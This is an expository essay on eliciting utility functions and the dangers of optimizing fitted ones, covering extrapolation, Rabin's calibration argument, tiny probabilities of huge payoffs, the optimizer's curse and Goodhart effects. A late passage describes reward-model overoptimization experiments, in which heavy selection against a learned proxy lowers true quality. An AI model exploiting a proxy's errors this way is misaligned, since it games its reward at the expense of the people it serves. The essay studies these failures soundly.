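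Suppose Alice is testing the soup, and one of the utility functions she considers possible is the true one. The others, one for each whole number n above 10, match it up to n teaspoons of salt and then rise by 1 for each further teaspoon. This class meets all the conditions, so her fitted preferences converge to the right one. But while she has tested nothing above 100 teaspoons, the function with n = 100 fits every answer. Its value is −170 at 100 teaspoons and rises back to 10 at 280. An optimizer using this function that can go past 280 will add as much salt as it can, which brings the true utility below −530. If Alice extends her tests to 1,000 teaspoons, the function with n = 1,000 still fits, and it rises back to 10 at 2,980 teaspoons, where the true utility is −5,930. More testing makes the fitted function correct over a longer range, but the remaining mistake is further out and worse.

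If the pot holds at most 300 teaspoons, convergence protects Bob in the long run. Alice's questions eventually come close to every amount the optimizer could choose. In each round, the optimizer picks an amount that the fitted preference ranks at least as high as every other. When the fitted preferences converge to Bob's, Bob must rank any limit of those picks at least as high as every other amount.

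Estimating a utility function accurately may take a very large number of comparisons. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a bound on the error for a bounded set of options that differ in d quantities. It assumes that no candidate utility function changes faster than some fixed rate and that the class of candidates isn't too rich. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of comparisons. With one quantity, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. With ten, it takes about a million times as many (2^20). A menu drawn from Dantzig's list has more than 500 quantities, so its bound would shrink far more slowly still, though the actual error may be well below the bound.

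The same paper warns that utilities can be wrong even when the ranking is right. Multiplying the true utility function by 1/k and adding a constant gives a function that ranks all options correctly for every k. But as k grows the function flattens, and in the limit it gives every option the same number. The paper avoids this by considering amounts of money between a lowest amount a and a highest amount b, and fixing the utilities of a and b at 0 and 1, which requires knowing in advance where the range ends.

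### What random tests can rule out

A more common way to check a fitted function is to draw options at random from a long list and see whether the person agrees with the function about each one, for example about whether the option is better than an ordinary supper. If the function misjudges a fraction p of the list, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

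*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons with more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a certain complication should still allow for a rate of up to 3%.

After 10,000 clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the function misjudges at most 0.03% of options, or 300,000 on a list of a billion. If it misjudged more than that, the chance of 10,000 clean tests would have been less than 5%. The true number may be zero, but an optimizer that searches the whole list does harm if even one terrible option has the highest score. If only one option were misjudged, a tester would have to check 950 million of the billion to have a 95% chance of finding it. For Dantzig's 3 × 10^150 possible menus, the same 0.03% limit allows about 10^147 mistakes.

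Some statisticians object to relying on such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a prior should include everything we know, and that a cautious limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. The paper adds that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. If we first treat every error rate as equally likely, after 10,000 clean tests we should expect about 100,000 misjudged options in the billion. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 50,000. Specific knowledge could matter much more than the choice between these two. Someone who knows that the fitted function ignores salt has reason to expect mistakes about salty menus, no matter how many ordinary menus have passed.

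The 3/n limit also applies only to the population the tester samples. Ten thousand random tests of soups with between 0 and 10 teaspoons would find no errors, and the limit of 0.03% would be correct for those soups. But the function would still get every comparison between 10 teaspoons and a larger amount wrong.

### Small worlds

A tester also has to decide how much detail to include in the description of each option. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls a simplified description of a decision a *small world*. A utility function that fits the choices in a small world may no longer fit when the options are described in more detail.

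Suppose the tester describes suppers as "stew", "soup", "sandwich" and "none", and the person's answers imply a utility of 0.8 for soup and 0.7 for the sandwich. Of the soups the person has in mind, 90% are mild, with a utility of 0.9, and 10% are far too salty, with a utility of −0.1. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8, so the simple description was accurate. Expected utility theory permits grouping outcomes this way if the group's utility is the probability-weighted average of its members' utilities. Now suppose an optimizer chooses the soups, and the salty ones are cheaper. It serves only those, and they still score 0.8 because the fitted function assigns the same utility to every soup. The person would rather have a sandwich, or even no supper. The 0.8 was correct for the original mixture of soups, which the optimizer changed.

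According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the statistician Glenn Shafer doubted that people have utilities before anyone elicits them. If people construct their utilities when asked, it may be difficult or impossible to ensure that utilities built at one level of description agree with those built at a finer level. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer concludes that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing.

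Savage was more cautious about the theory than many of its later users. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) recounts that he called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. Binmore's explanation is that people have to work to make their judgements consistent. Savage's own first answers to Allais's choices violated the theory, and he revised them when someone pointed this out. People can finish this work only in a small world, where they can examine in advance every situation they might face and everything they might learn. Binmore compares applying the theory more widely to using Euclid's geometry on the whole earth. The angles of any triangle that the ancient Greeks could have measured locally add up to very nearly 180°, but a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other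 has three right angles, which add up to 270°.

Savage's ideal decision maker has already taken everything into account, at least implicitly, so spelling out a further consideration never changes their choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this ideal. It accepts that people change their minds in this way and proposes that they enlarge their model of a decision as they deliberate. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, similarly studies decisions whose future branches nobody can describe in full beforehand. Both proposals assume that someone is still deliberating when the new consideration turns up, which isn't true if the tester has handed over a fixed function and is no longer involved.

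### When is extrapolation justified?

Economists routinely predict choices that people haven't made yet. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) infers how consumers would rank items they haven't ranked, using the items' attributes and the rankings of similar consumers, and illustrates the method with sales from an online wine shop. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents a model in which choices from menus of two and three options determine how a person chooses from every larger menu. These predictions are reasonable if their assumptions hold, and they stay close to the data. The larger menus contain the same options as the small ones, and a new wine mostly resembles other wines. The wine model would be a poor basis for predicting how much people would enjoy a wine with ten times the usual salt, because that wine would be far from the data.

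How far we can safely go beyond the tested options depends on how fast utility can change. Suppose we know that the true utility of the soup never changes by more than 2 per teaspoon. Since 10 teaspoons are worth 10, 11 must be worth at least 8 and 12 at least 6. At 100 teaspoons, we know only that the utility is between −170 and 190. In this example, the true utility equals the lower limit at every amount above 10 teaspoons, so we couldn't raise that limit without more information.

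The tested choices don't determine the figure of 2 per teaspoon, because a utility function that falls by 2,000 per teaspoon after the tenth fits them just as well. The figure has to come from knowledge of what salt does to soup and to people. For example, Dantzig's doctor could have ruled out 200 bouillon cubes without hearing Dantzig compare any menus.

A tester can also check an extrapolation by holding back some of the data. The tester would fit the function to the soups with 0 to 8 teaspoons, use it to predict the person's judgements about 9 and 10, and then ask the person. This useful check would expose many bad functions, but here the prediction would succeed, because the true function doesn't turn until 10. Newton's physics had the same problem. Its rule that velocities add up held at every speed anyone could then measure, but it fails near the speed of light. Binmore says nobody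 thinks Newton should have looked into that possibility.

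## Is there a right answer about extreme options for the function to match?

The soup with 100 teaspoons of salt had a true utility of −170, and the tester's only mistake was not asking about it. Asking about an extreme option helps if the person has a judgement about it that is compatible with their other judgements. But ordinary judgements sometimes commit an expected-utility maximizer to conclusions about extreme options that almost nobody accepts. For some extreme options, it is unclear whether anyone has a judgement at all.

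### From a $100 bet to a $12 million bet

Many people would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Economists usually explain this by saying that an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have, so gaining $110 adds less utility than losing $100 takes away. Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) presents a calibration theorem that makes this explanation very hard to believe. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility, never values an extra dollar more than the one before, and refuses the bet at every level of wealth from $100 to $300,000. Then at $290,000 they must also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $2,000 or gain $12 million.

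Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, explains the idea behind the proof. Someone who refuses the small bet at wealth w values the $110 above w no more than the $100 below it, so the average dollar above w is worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar below. The value of a dollar never rises as wealth grows, so the last $100 of those $110 can't be worth more per dollar than the whole $110. The $100 just below w + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the $100 just below w. The person also refuses the bet at w + 110, so the same argument applies there, and the bound shrinks by another factor of 10/11 with every additional $110 of wealth.

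Start at $290,000, and let the $100 just below that level be worth 1 per dollar on average. Above that level, the next $110 are worth at most 100 in total, the $110 after that at most 100 × 10/11, and so on. This series never adds up to more than 1,100. After 90 steps, at $299,900, each further dollar is worth at most (10/11)^90, or about 0.00019, so the rest of the $12 million adds at most about 2,260. The whole prize is therefore worth less than 3,400. Below $290,000, the value of a dollar rises by a factor of at least 11/10 every $110, so the $2,000 that the person might lose are worth more than 5,000, and the person refuses the bet.

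In the soup example, many functions fitted the tested options, and the tester happened to pick a bad one. Here, every function of total wealth that fits the small refusals, and in which an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as wealth grows, implies the same absurd refusal of the $12 million bet. If the person would gladly take that bet, as most people surely would, then none of these functions is their true utility.

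### Does anyone really refuse the small bet at every wealth level?

Some economists replied that no sensible expected-utility maximizer would refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) shows that refusing it over a much narrower range still implies extreme choices. An expected-utility maximizer who refuses the bet over a range of $20,000 must, at the bottom of that range, refuse to pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million, a chance worth $100 on average. One who refuses it over a range of $30,000 must, at the top of that range, turn down a gamble with a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing $30,000 and otherwise a gain of $1 million.

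Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, object that nobody can test the original premise directly, because an experimenter can't move one person through every level of wealth up to $300,000. They also point out that the theorem assumes people assign utility to their total wealth. If people instead assign utility to income, meaning the change from their current wealth, every bet is measured from zero. Refusing the bet at a wealth of $1,000 and refusing it at $290,000 then reflect the same part of the utility function, so the factors of 10/11 never multiply. Cox and Sadiraj construct a utility function of this kind under which a person rejects the small bet but accepts reasonable large ones.

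Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, did vary each person's wealth, though only a little. They gave 590 students 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. The sure amounts ran from $15 to $135, while the possible gains and losses relative to them stayed much the same. The estimated chance that a student took the sure amount was 68% when it was $15 and 33% when it was $135. So these students didn't refuse small bets at every level of wealth, and Rabin's conclusion doesn't follow for them. But the result also fits poorly with the theory that people assign utility to total wealth. An extra $120 is trivial beside what a student will earn in a lifetime, so on that theory it should hardly have changed the answers.

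Other experiments support the premise. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) credits *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2013) with the first evidence that people show the pattern Rabin assumed. It attributes the pattern to *reference dependence*, which means that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. For example, someone who has just received €100 might refuse an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. They may feel differently if, instead of receiving the €100 first, they are offered a choice between €100 for sure and an even chance of €90 or €111. The final amounts are the same, but only the first description presents one of them as a loss.

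If Bleichrodt and colleagues are right, no function of final wealth can match all of a person's answers. A function of gains and losses can match more of them, again by describing the outcomes more finely until the judgements fit. But someone then has to choose the starting point from which gains and losses are measured in each decision. When two descriptions of the same money produce different answers, the fitted function will depend on which description the tester used.

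Giving up expected utility doesn't necessarily help either. Safra and Segal extend Rabin's argument to many theories that give a person only the local utility functions Machina described. They add an assumption about how risk aversion changes as wealth or the gamble changes. Under that assumption, if a person refuses the small bet at many wealth levels, the value of each extra dollar must shrink rapidly in a single local function, as Rabin described. The absurd refusals then follow for the person's whole ranking. The version they published in 2008 extends the claim to non-expected-utility theories in general.

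Their 2006 draft also contains an exception. Suppose a person evaluates a gamble by comparing its prizes with the sure amount they find equally good, and gives each dollar above that amount half the weight of each dollar below it. They reject a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain less than $200, and they accept every 50–50 bet whose gain is more than twice its loss. These answers are sensible for both small and large bets. The local utility functions in this example have a kink, so the draft's theorems don't apply.

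### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The same problem arises without money. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that will almost certainly fail.

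The table shows how two expected-utility maximizers evaluate these deals. The first counts every year equally. The second assigns t years a utility of t/(t + 100), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it.

| Trades made | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected utility with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.4990 |
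| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 99,501 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 994,015 | 0.9939 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^−22 | about 10^49,978 | 1.9 × 10^−22 |

The first person makes all 50,000 trades and almost certainly dies that night. The second stops after five and would refuse the sixth no matter how many years the devil offered.

Beckstead and Thomas call the first attitude *reckless* and the second *timid*. A reckless person would give up any sure payoff for any chance above zero, however small, of a large enough payoff. A timid person will sometimes refuse a slightly lower probability in return for a larger payoff, no matter how much larger, and this remains true however strictly we define "slightly".

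Whether someone who maximizes expected utility is reckless or timid depends on whether their utility has an upper limit. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. If there is no limit, then for any sure payoff x and probability p, some payoff y has a utility greater than u(x)/p. The gamble on y has an expected utility of p × u(y), which is more than u(x), so the person is reckless. If there is a limit M, consider a payoff whose utility is already more than 99.9% of M. Multiplying its probability by 0.999 lowers expected utility by more than any larger payoff could restore, since no payoff has a utility above M, so the person is timid.

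Other theories face the same choice unless they give up transitivity. For a person who isn't timid, there is always a larger payoff that justifies a slightly lower probability. Starting from any sure payoff, a finite number of such steps brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the person is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of the value of gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. They find the first two implausible for many kinds of goods, and aren't inclined towards the third.

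Recklessness has obvious drawbacks. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024), which calls it "fanaticism", describes a donor choosing between a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives and research into a mythical substance. The research has a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives, which averages out at a billion, so someone who maximizes expected lives must fund the research. Such a person must also value a "St. Petersburg" coin above any finite number of lives. The coin is flipped until it lands heads, and it produces 2 lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the average, so the average is infinite even though every possible result is finite.

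Stopping after five of the devil's trades looks sensible by comparison, but timidity causes problems in other cases. How close the world is to the upper limit depends on everything of value in it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could therefore count for almost nothing, merely because many good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

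Barrett describes an even stranger case, in which the world almost certainly contains 10^10 happy lives but has a 1 in 10^18 chance of containing only one. One option adds 10^60 lives if the world is the large one, and another adds a single life if it is the small one. If 10^10 lives already bring utility close enough to its limit, the second option has the higher expected utility. Barrett calls this ranking worse than fanatical because it favours a tiny chance of a tiny gain over a near-certainty of an enormous one.

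Barrett therefore looks for a moderate theory that discounts tiny probabilities instead of limiting utility. Ignoring every outcome with a tiny probability doesn't work, because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. A better version ignores the extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, it ignores any payoff so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below one in a million, and it treats very bad payoffs the same way.

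Under this version, the donor gives the money to the charity in the first example. But if there is also a 1% chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever the donor does, the chance of such a good outcome is above the threshold. The theory then counts that outcome, and the donor must fund the research. Barrett is most attracted to a theory that discounts tiny probabilities of *making* an enormous difference, which avoids this result. None of these discounting rules maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function.

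Someone who finds both recklessness and timidity unacceptable may have judgements that no utility function fits. Suppose they think each of the devil's 50,000 deals gives them a better ticket than the one they hold, but they prefer the first ticket to the last. These 50,001 judgements form a cycle.

If a tester leaves out any one of the comparisons, though, some function fits the rest. A tester who asked only about the trades would find that a function counting every year equally fits every answer. Another, who asked about the first 1,000 trades and the comparison between the first and last tickets, could fit a function with an upper limit. The two functions lead to opposite choices about enormous payoffs, even though the person has endorsed every judgement behind both.

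### Where moral theories part

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander (2018) suggests why our concepts might break down in this way. A child learns what "happy" means from clear cases, such as being told that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and a prisoner in chronic pain isn't. The millionaire has a higher opinion of their life than the prisoner, more pleasant feelings and perhaps a greater sense of meaning, so the examples don't show which of these happiness consists of. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier and never notice that they had learned different concepts.

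People would notice that measures of well-being differ if they compared countries near the top. According to Alexander, Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are.

Alexander thinks moral theories are related in the same way. They agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, partly because we wouldn't take a theory seriously if it disagreed. At their extremes, though, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends spending all our time singing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland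 and then split towards opposite ends of the map. The same conflict can occur within one person whose morality amounts to "follow all the lines at once". That person has clear guidance where the theories agree, but finds the extreme outcome of every theory repugnant.

An unsigned reply, *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, rejects the premise that the components of happiness go together. Its examples are the head of a start-up who is miserable with stress but finds the work deeply meaningful, and soldiers who both hated and loved war. Meaning and pleasant feeling might be negatively correlated or uncorrelated. The reply concludes that anyone can pick examples to suit the story they prefer, since nobody can survey every way of living.

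This is a fair objection to the claim about happiness, but it doesn't remove the problem for a fitted function. The difference between the two people's concepts is hidden because meaning and pleasure are correlated in the cases they have seen. If meaning and pleasure often conflict in ordinary life, a tester can learn much more from ordinary choices about how a person trades one against the other. The tester still won't know whether the same trade-off holds for a life with a thousand times the usual meaning and no pleasure.

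### Do people have judgements about extreme options at all?

The idea of true utility assumes that the fitted function has something to match. Whether it does for extreme options depends on where judgements about those options come from.

On one view, a person already has an answer if enough reflection would produce one. A reader of Alexander's essay proposes imagining someone with plenty of time, information and arguments. Any conclusion they would eventually reach is their actual moral judgement, and if they wouldn't reach one, the options are incomparable for them. True utility is then the function, if there is one, that represents these conclusions, so a fitted function can be wrong about an option that nobody has ever thought of.

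Barrett reports that opposition to fanaticism grows stronger as we think about it, which is some evidence that reflection leads to an answer. But other philosophers have thought about the same examples at length and now defend fanaticism. Another reader of Alexander's essay suggests that several copies of one person, given the same arguments, might reach different conclusions because of something irrelevant, such as their mood. In that case, ideal reflection would produce several true utilities, and nothing about the person would favour one over the others. After reflection, the person might also still be convinced of every step in the devil's series but unwilling to accept the last ticket, and then there would be no true utility.

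The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic developed a different view, close to Shafer's, that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In 1971, they reported experiments with pairs of bets, one offering a good chance of a modest prize and the other a smaller chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the first bet but demanded a higher price to sell the second. If people's ranking of two simple bets can depend on whether they are asked to choose between them or price them, we should expect answers about 10^50,000 years of life to be at least as sensitive to the wording of the question.

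A constructed judgement can still be a considered one. But before the person constructs it, there may be no fact about which way it will go, and the tester's questions help determine it. True utility would then be well defined for familiar options and indeterminate for more extreme ones. We could represent the person by a set of functions that rank ordinary options the same way but some extreme ones differently, much as we can for someone with preferential gaps. When these functions rank different options highest, the regret from choosing one of those options has no single value. More testing would produce more answers, but they wouldn't measure a preference that already existed.

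A third view is that if a good theory explains our ordinary judgements, perhaps we should accept its strange implications about extreme cases. The economist Paul Samuelson took this attitude towards a colleague who refused a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse one such bet at every level of wealth in a wide enough range should also refuse a package of 100 of them. Most people find the package very attractive. It gains $5,000 on average, and according to Rabin it has only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson suggested that people like it because they wrongly treat such small probabilities as zero.

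Rabin disagrees. To refuse the package for the reason Samuelson gave, the colleague would have to value a dollar about 8 × 10^20 times as much when $10,000 poorer. Rabin thinks economists correctly derived an absurd consequence of their theory and then insisted that people follow it.

On this third view, true utility is whatever the correct theory assigns, so it may differ from the function that would represent the person's own judgements. An optimizer's choice might horrify the person and still be right. This also removes the usual way of catching a mistake, since someone with a bad theory can dismiss the horror in the same way. Barrett compares theories of decision to classical mechanics, which works for moderate sizes and speeds and fails at the extremes. Physicists could discover that failure by measuring fast and tiny things. For extreme options, people's judgements about them seem to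 be the only possible substitute for those measurements, and on this view we should overrule those judgements.

The disagreement matters less for some extreme options than for others. Thoughtful people can differ about whether to give up a 0.1% chance of survival for ten times as many years, and there may be no right answer. But Dantzig needed no theory or long reflection to reject a cup of hot water with four bouillon cubes. Every function that could plausibly represent his judgements ranks a daily ration of 200 cubes below an ordinary supper, even if those functions rank the devil's tickets differently, so a fitted function that ranks the cubes first is wrong on all three views.

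## Why does an optimizer pick the options on which the fit is wrong?

Suppose a fitted function is right about almost every menu and badly overrates a few. Someone who picked a menu at random would almost certainly get one that the function rates correctly. An optimizer picks the menu with the highest score, and a menu can score high because it is overrated. The optimizer is therefore much more likely than the random picker to choose one of the few overrated menus.

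### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study someone who must choose between options by estimating their values. Suppose there are three options, each with a true value of 0. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of errors fall between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is above 0 seven times in eight, because it is below 0 only when all three are. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets 0.

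The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any estimates that are right on average. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's error, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so A's must average zero or more.

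Disappointment here doesn't imply regret, because the three options are equally good and picking any of them loses nothing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the curse is an overly optimistic naive estimate of the result, not a bad decision by the optimizer.

The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The disappointment figures are from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which corrects a simulation error that had made the original ones too low (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example).

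Shared errors also matter less, because a mistake that raises every score equally can't change which option comes first. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the optimizer picks an overestimated option 75% of the time. If the errors always match, that falls to 50%, and the average disappointment is zero.

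### When every score is equally reliable

Now suppose the options' true utilities also vary, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each option's score is its true utility plus an independent error with the same distribution. What is the true utility, on average, of an option that scores t?

A score of t can come from any true utility v combined with an error of t − v. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

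exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(t − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − t/2)²) × exp(−t²/4).

The last factor is the same for every v, so the true utility of an option scoring t follows a bell curve centred on t/2. On average, half of a high score is true utility and half is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula, in which the share that is true utility equals the variance of true utility divided by the sum of the variances of true utility and error.

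The table shows what happens, on average, when an optimizer draws N options and picks the one with the highest score.

| Options searched | Score of the pick | True utility of the pick | Disappointment | Best true utility available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.42 |

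As the optimizer searches more options, disappointment and regret grow, but so does the true utility of its pick. The pick also becomes less likely to be worse than an average option. With N options, that probability is 1 in N + 1, because an option scoring t has a true utility below the average of 0 exactly as often as a new random option scores above t. With a million options, it is about one in a million.

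So these errors alone don't cause a disaster, and someone who sees only the scores should still pick the highest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign". Among options with higher and higher scores, the correlation between score and true utility fades towards zero, but the average true utility keeps rising without limit. The paper proves the same for errors that are correlated with true utility, as long as both follow bell curves and the errors vary less than true utility does. If the errors vary more, harder selection can lower the average true utility, but only if score and true utility are negatively correlated over all options, which a tester would notice by checking random options.

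Some recent experiments fit this explanation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large AI model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best quality they reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts for someone picking among draws from a bell curve with limited comparisons. But they recorded each small model's result at the number of answers that gave the best quality, so the pattern doesn't show what happens when someone searches through more answers than that.

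### When some scores are less reliable than others

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in which picking the option with the highest score usually means picking a bad one, even though every score is right on average. Five options are worth 10 each, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100.

The highest score among the five good options averages about 12.3. A bad option scores less than that only if its error is below 32.3, about a third of a standard deviation, which has a probability of about 0.627. All five bad options score below 12.3 with a probability of about 0.627^5, or 0.097, so the optimizer picks a bad option about nine times in ten. On average, its pick scores about 99 but is worth about −17, which is worse than the average of −5 from choosing at random.

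Someone who knew which scores were unreliable could lower them before choosing. Even without that knowledge, a few tests would reveal a problem, because the function ranks a random good option above a random bad one only 62% of the time.

The problem is much harder to notice if the unreliable options are rare. Suppose only one option in 1,000 is of the bad kind. A tester who checks 100 random options has a 90% chance of seeing none of them. The result for an optimizer then depends on how many options it searches:

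| Options searched | Chance that the pick is bad | Average true utility of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.97 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 97% | −19 |

Every row uses the same function. A small search almost always returns an option worth 10, while a large one almost always returns a bad option whose value the function greatly overestimates.

### Regressional and extremal effects

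Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's Curse* by combining the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* reports his claim that even a neutral search for high proxy values will favour places where the proxy exceeds the true value. The claim covers both the bell-curve case, where the pick is merely less good than it looks, and Dantzig's 200 bouillon cubes. Yudkowsky concedes that the exact conditions for the curse still need working out, and mentions the bell-curve case as one where the highest score remains the best choice.

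Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes *regressional* from *extremal* effects. A regressional effect occurs whenever a score contains some error, because selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. An extremal effect occurs when options with extreme scores differ from the ordinary options on which people observed the link between score and value. Garrabrant illustrates both with basketball, where height helps. The regressional example is that a random seven-footer in their twenties probably plays worse than the best player who is six foot three. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A coach who knows only people's heights should still prefer the seven-footer to someone of average height, but shouldn't pick Wadlow.

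*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides extremal effects into two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, the fitted function is a simplification that works only in the range where it was fitted. Suppose the true utility of x teaspoons of salt in a very large pot of soup is x − x³/3000. Up to 10 teaspoons, the second term is at most 1/3, and the simpler function x ranks every soup correctly. At 100 teaspoons, the simpler function gives 100, but the true utility is −233. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself changes at some point, as it did after the tenth teaspoon in the earlier soup example.

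Limits on which options exist can also produce an extremal effect, even in the bell-curve case. Garrabrant imagines plotting each option with its score on one axis and its true utility on the other, and keeping only the points inside a circle around the average option. Suppose the circle has a radius of 5 standard deviations. Options scoring 3 can have a true utility as high as 4, but those scoring 4.9 can't exceed 1, and the only option scoring 5 has a true utility of 0. At first, searching more options improves the pick. With a large enough search, the pick has a score near 5 and is hardly better than an average option.

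Like Aouad and colleagues, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models on its labels. As they selected answers more strongly for a high score from a small model, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and later fell. If the small model's errors had been independent and had followed a bell curve with the same spread for every answer, the large model's scores would have kept rising. Errors with more frequent extreme values than a bell curve could also explain the fall, but Gao and colleagues think extremal effects are mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a small model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then favours answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues didn't separately test whether such effects caused the fall.

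### Why average agreement says little about the top score

*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* includes an example in which a utility function is wrong about only one of 1,001 options. The function gives the options scores from 0 to 1,000, and every option is worth exactly its score, except the one that scores 1,000, which is worth 0. The correlation between score and true utility is 0.994, and the function ranks 99.8% of all pairs correctly. A tester who checks 100 random options has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But an optimizer that can choose any option always picks the one with the highest score, which is the one the function gets wrong.

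The average error counts every option equally, but the result of an optimization depends only on the option chosen. A low average error therefore protects the optimizer only if there is some reason to think the top-scoring option is like the others. In the bell-curve case there is such a reason, because the same rule produces every error, but here there is none.

More data of the same kind may not help either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, describe a treatment whose dose can be anything from 0 to 1. In one version of their example, the benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99 and then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst observes the benefit at an unlimited number of random doses and fits a straight line through zero, with a slope of 99.5 and a root-mean-square error of about 6. The predicted benefit is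 highest at a dose of 1, so the analyst would recommend that dose and expect a benefit of 99.5, but the true benefit is 0.

If the analyst checked this prediction by fitting a second line to separate data, that line would be identical to the first and would confirm the mistaken prediction. Trying the recommended dose would expose the mistake immediately. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single dose, but they argue that when options differ in many ways at once, a fitted function can much more easily be wrong about a few of them.

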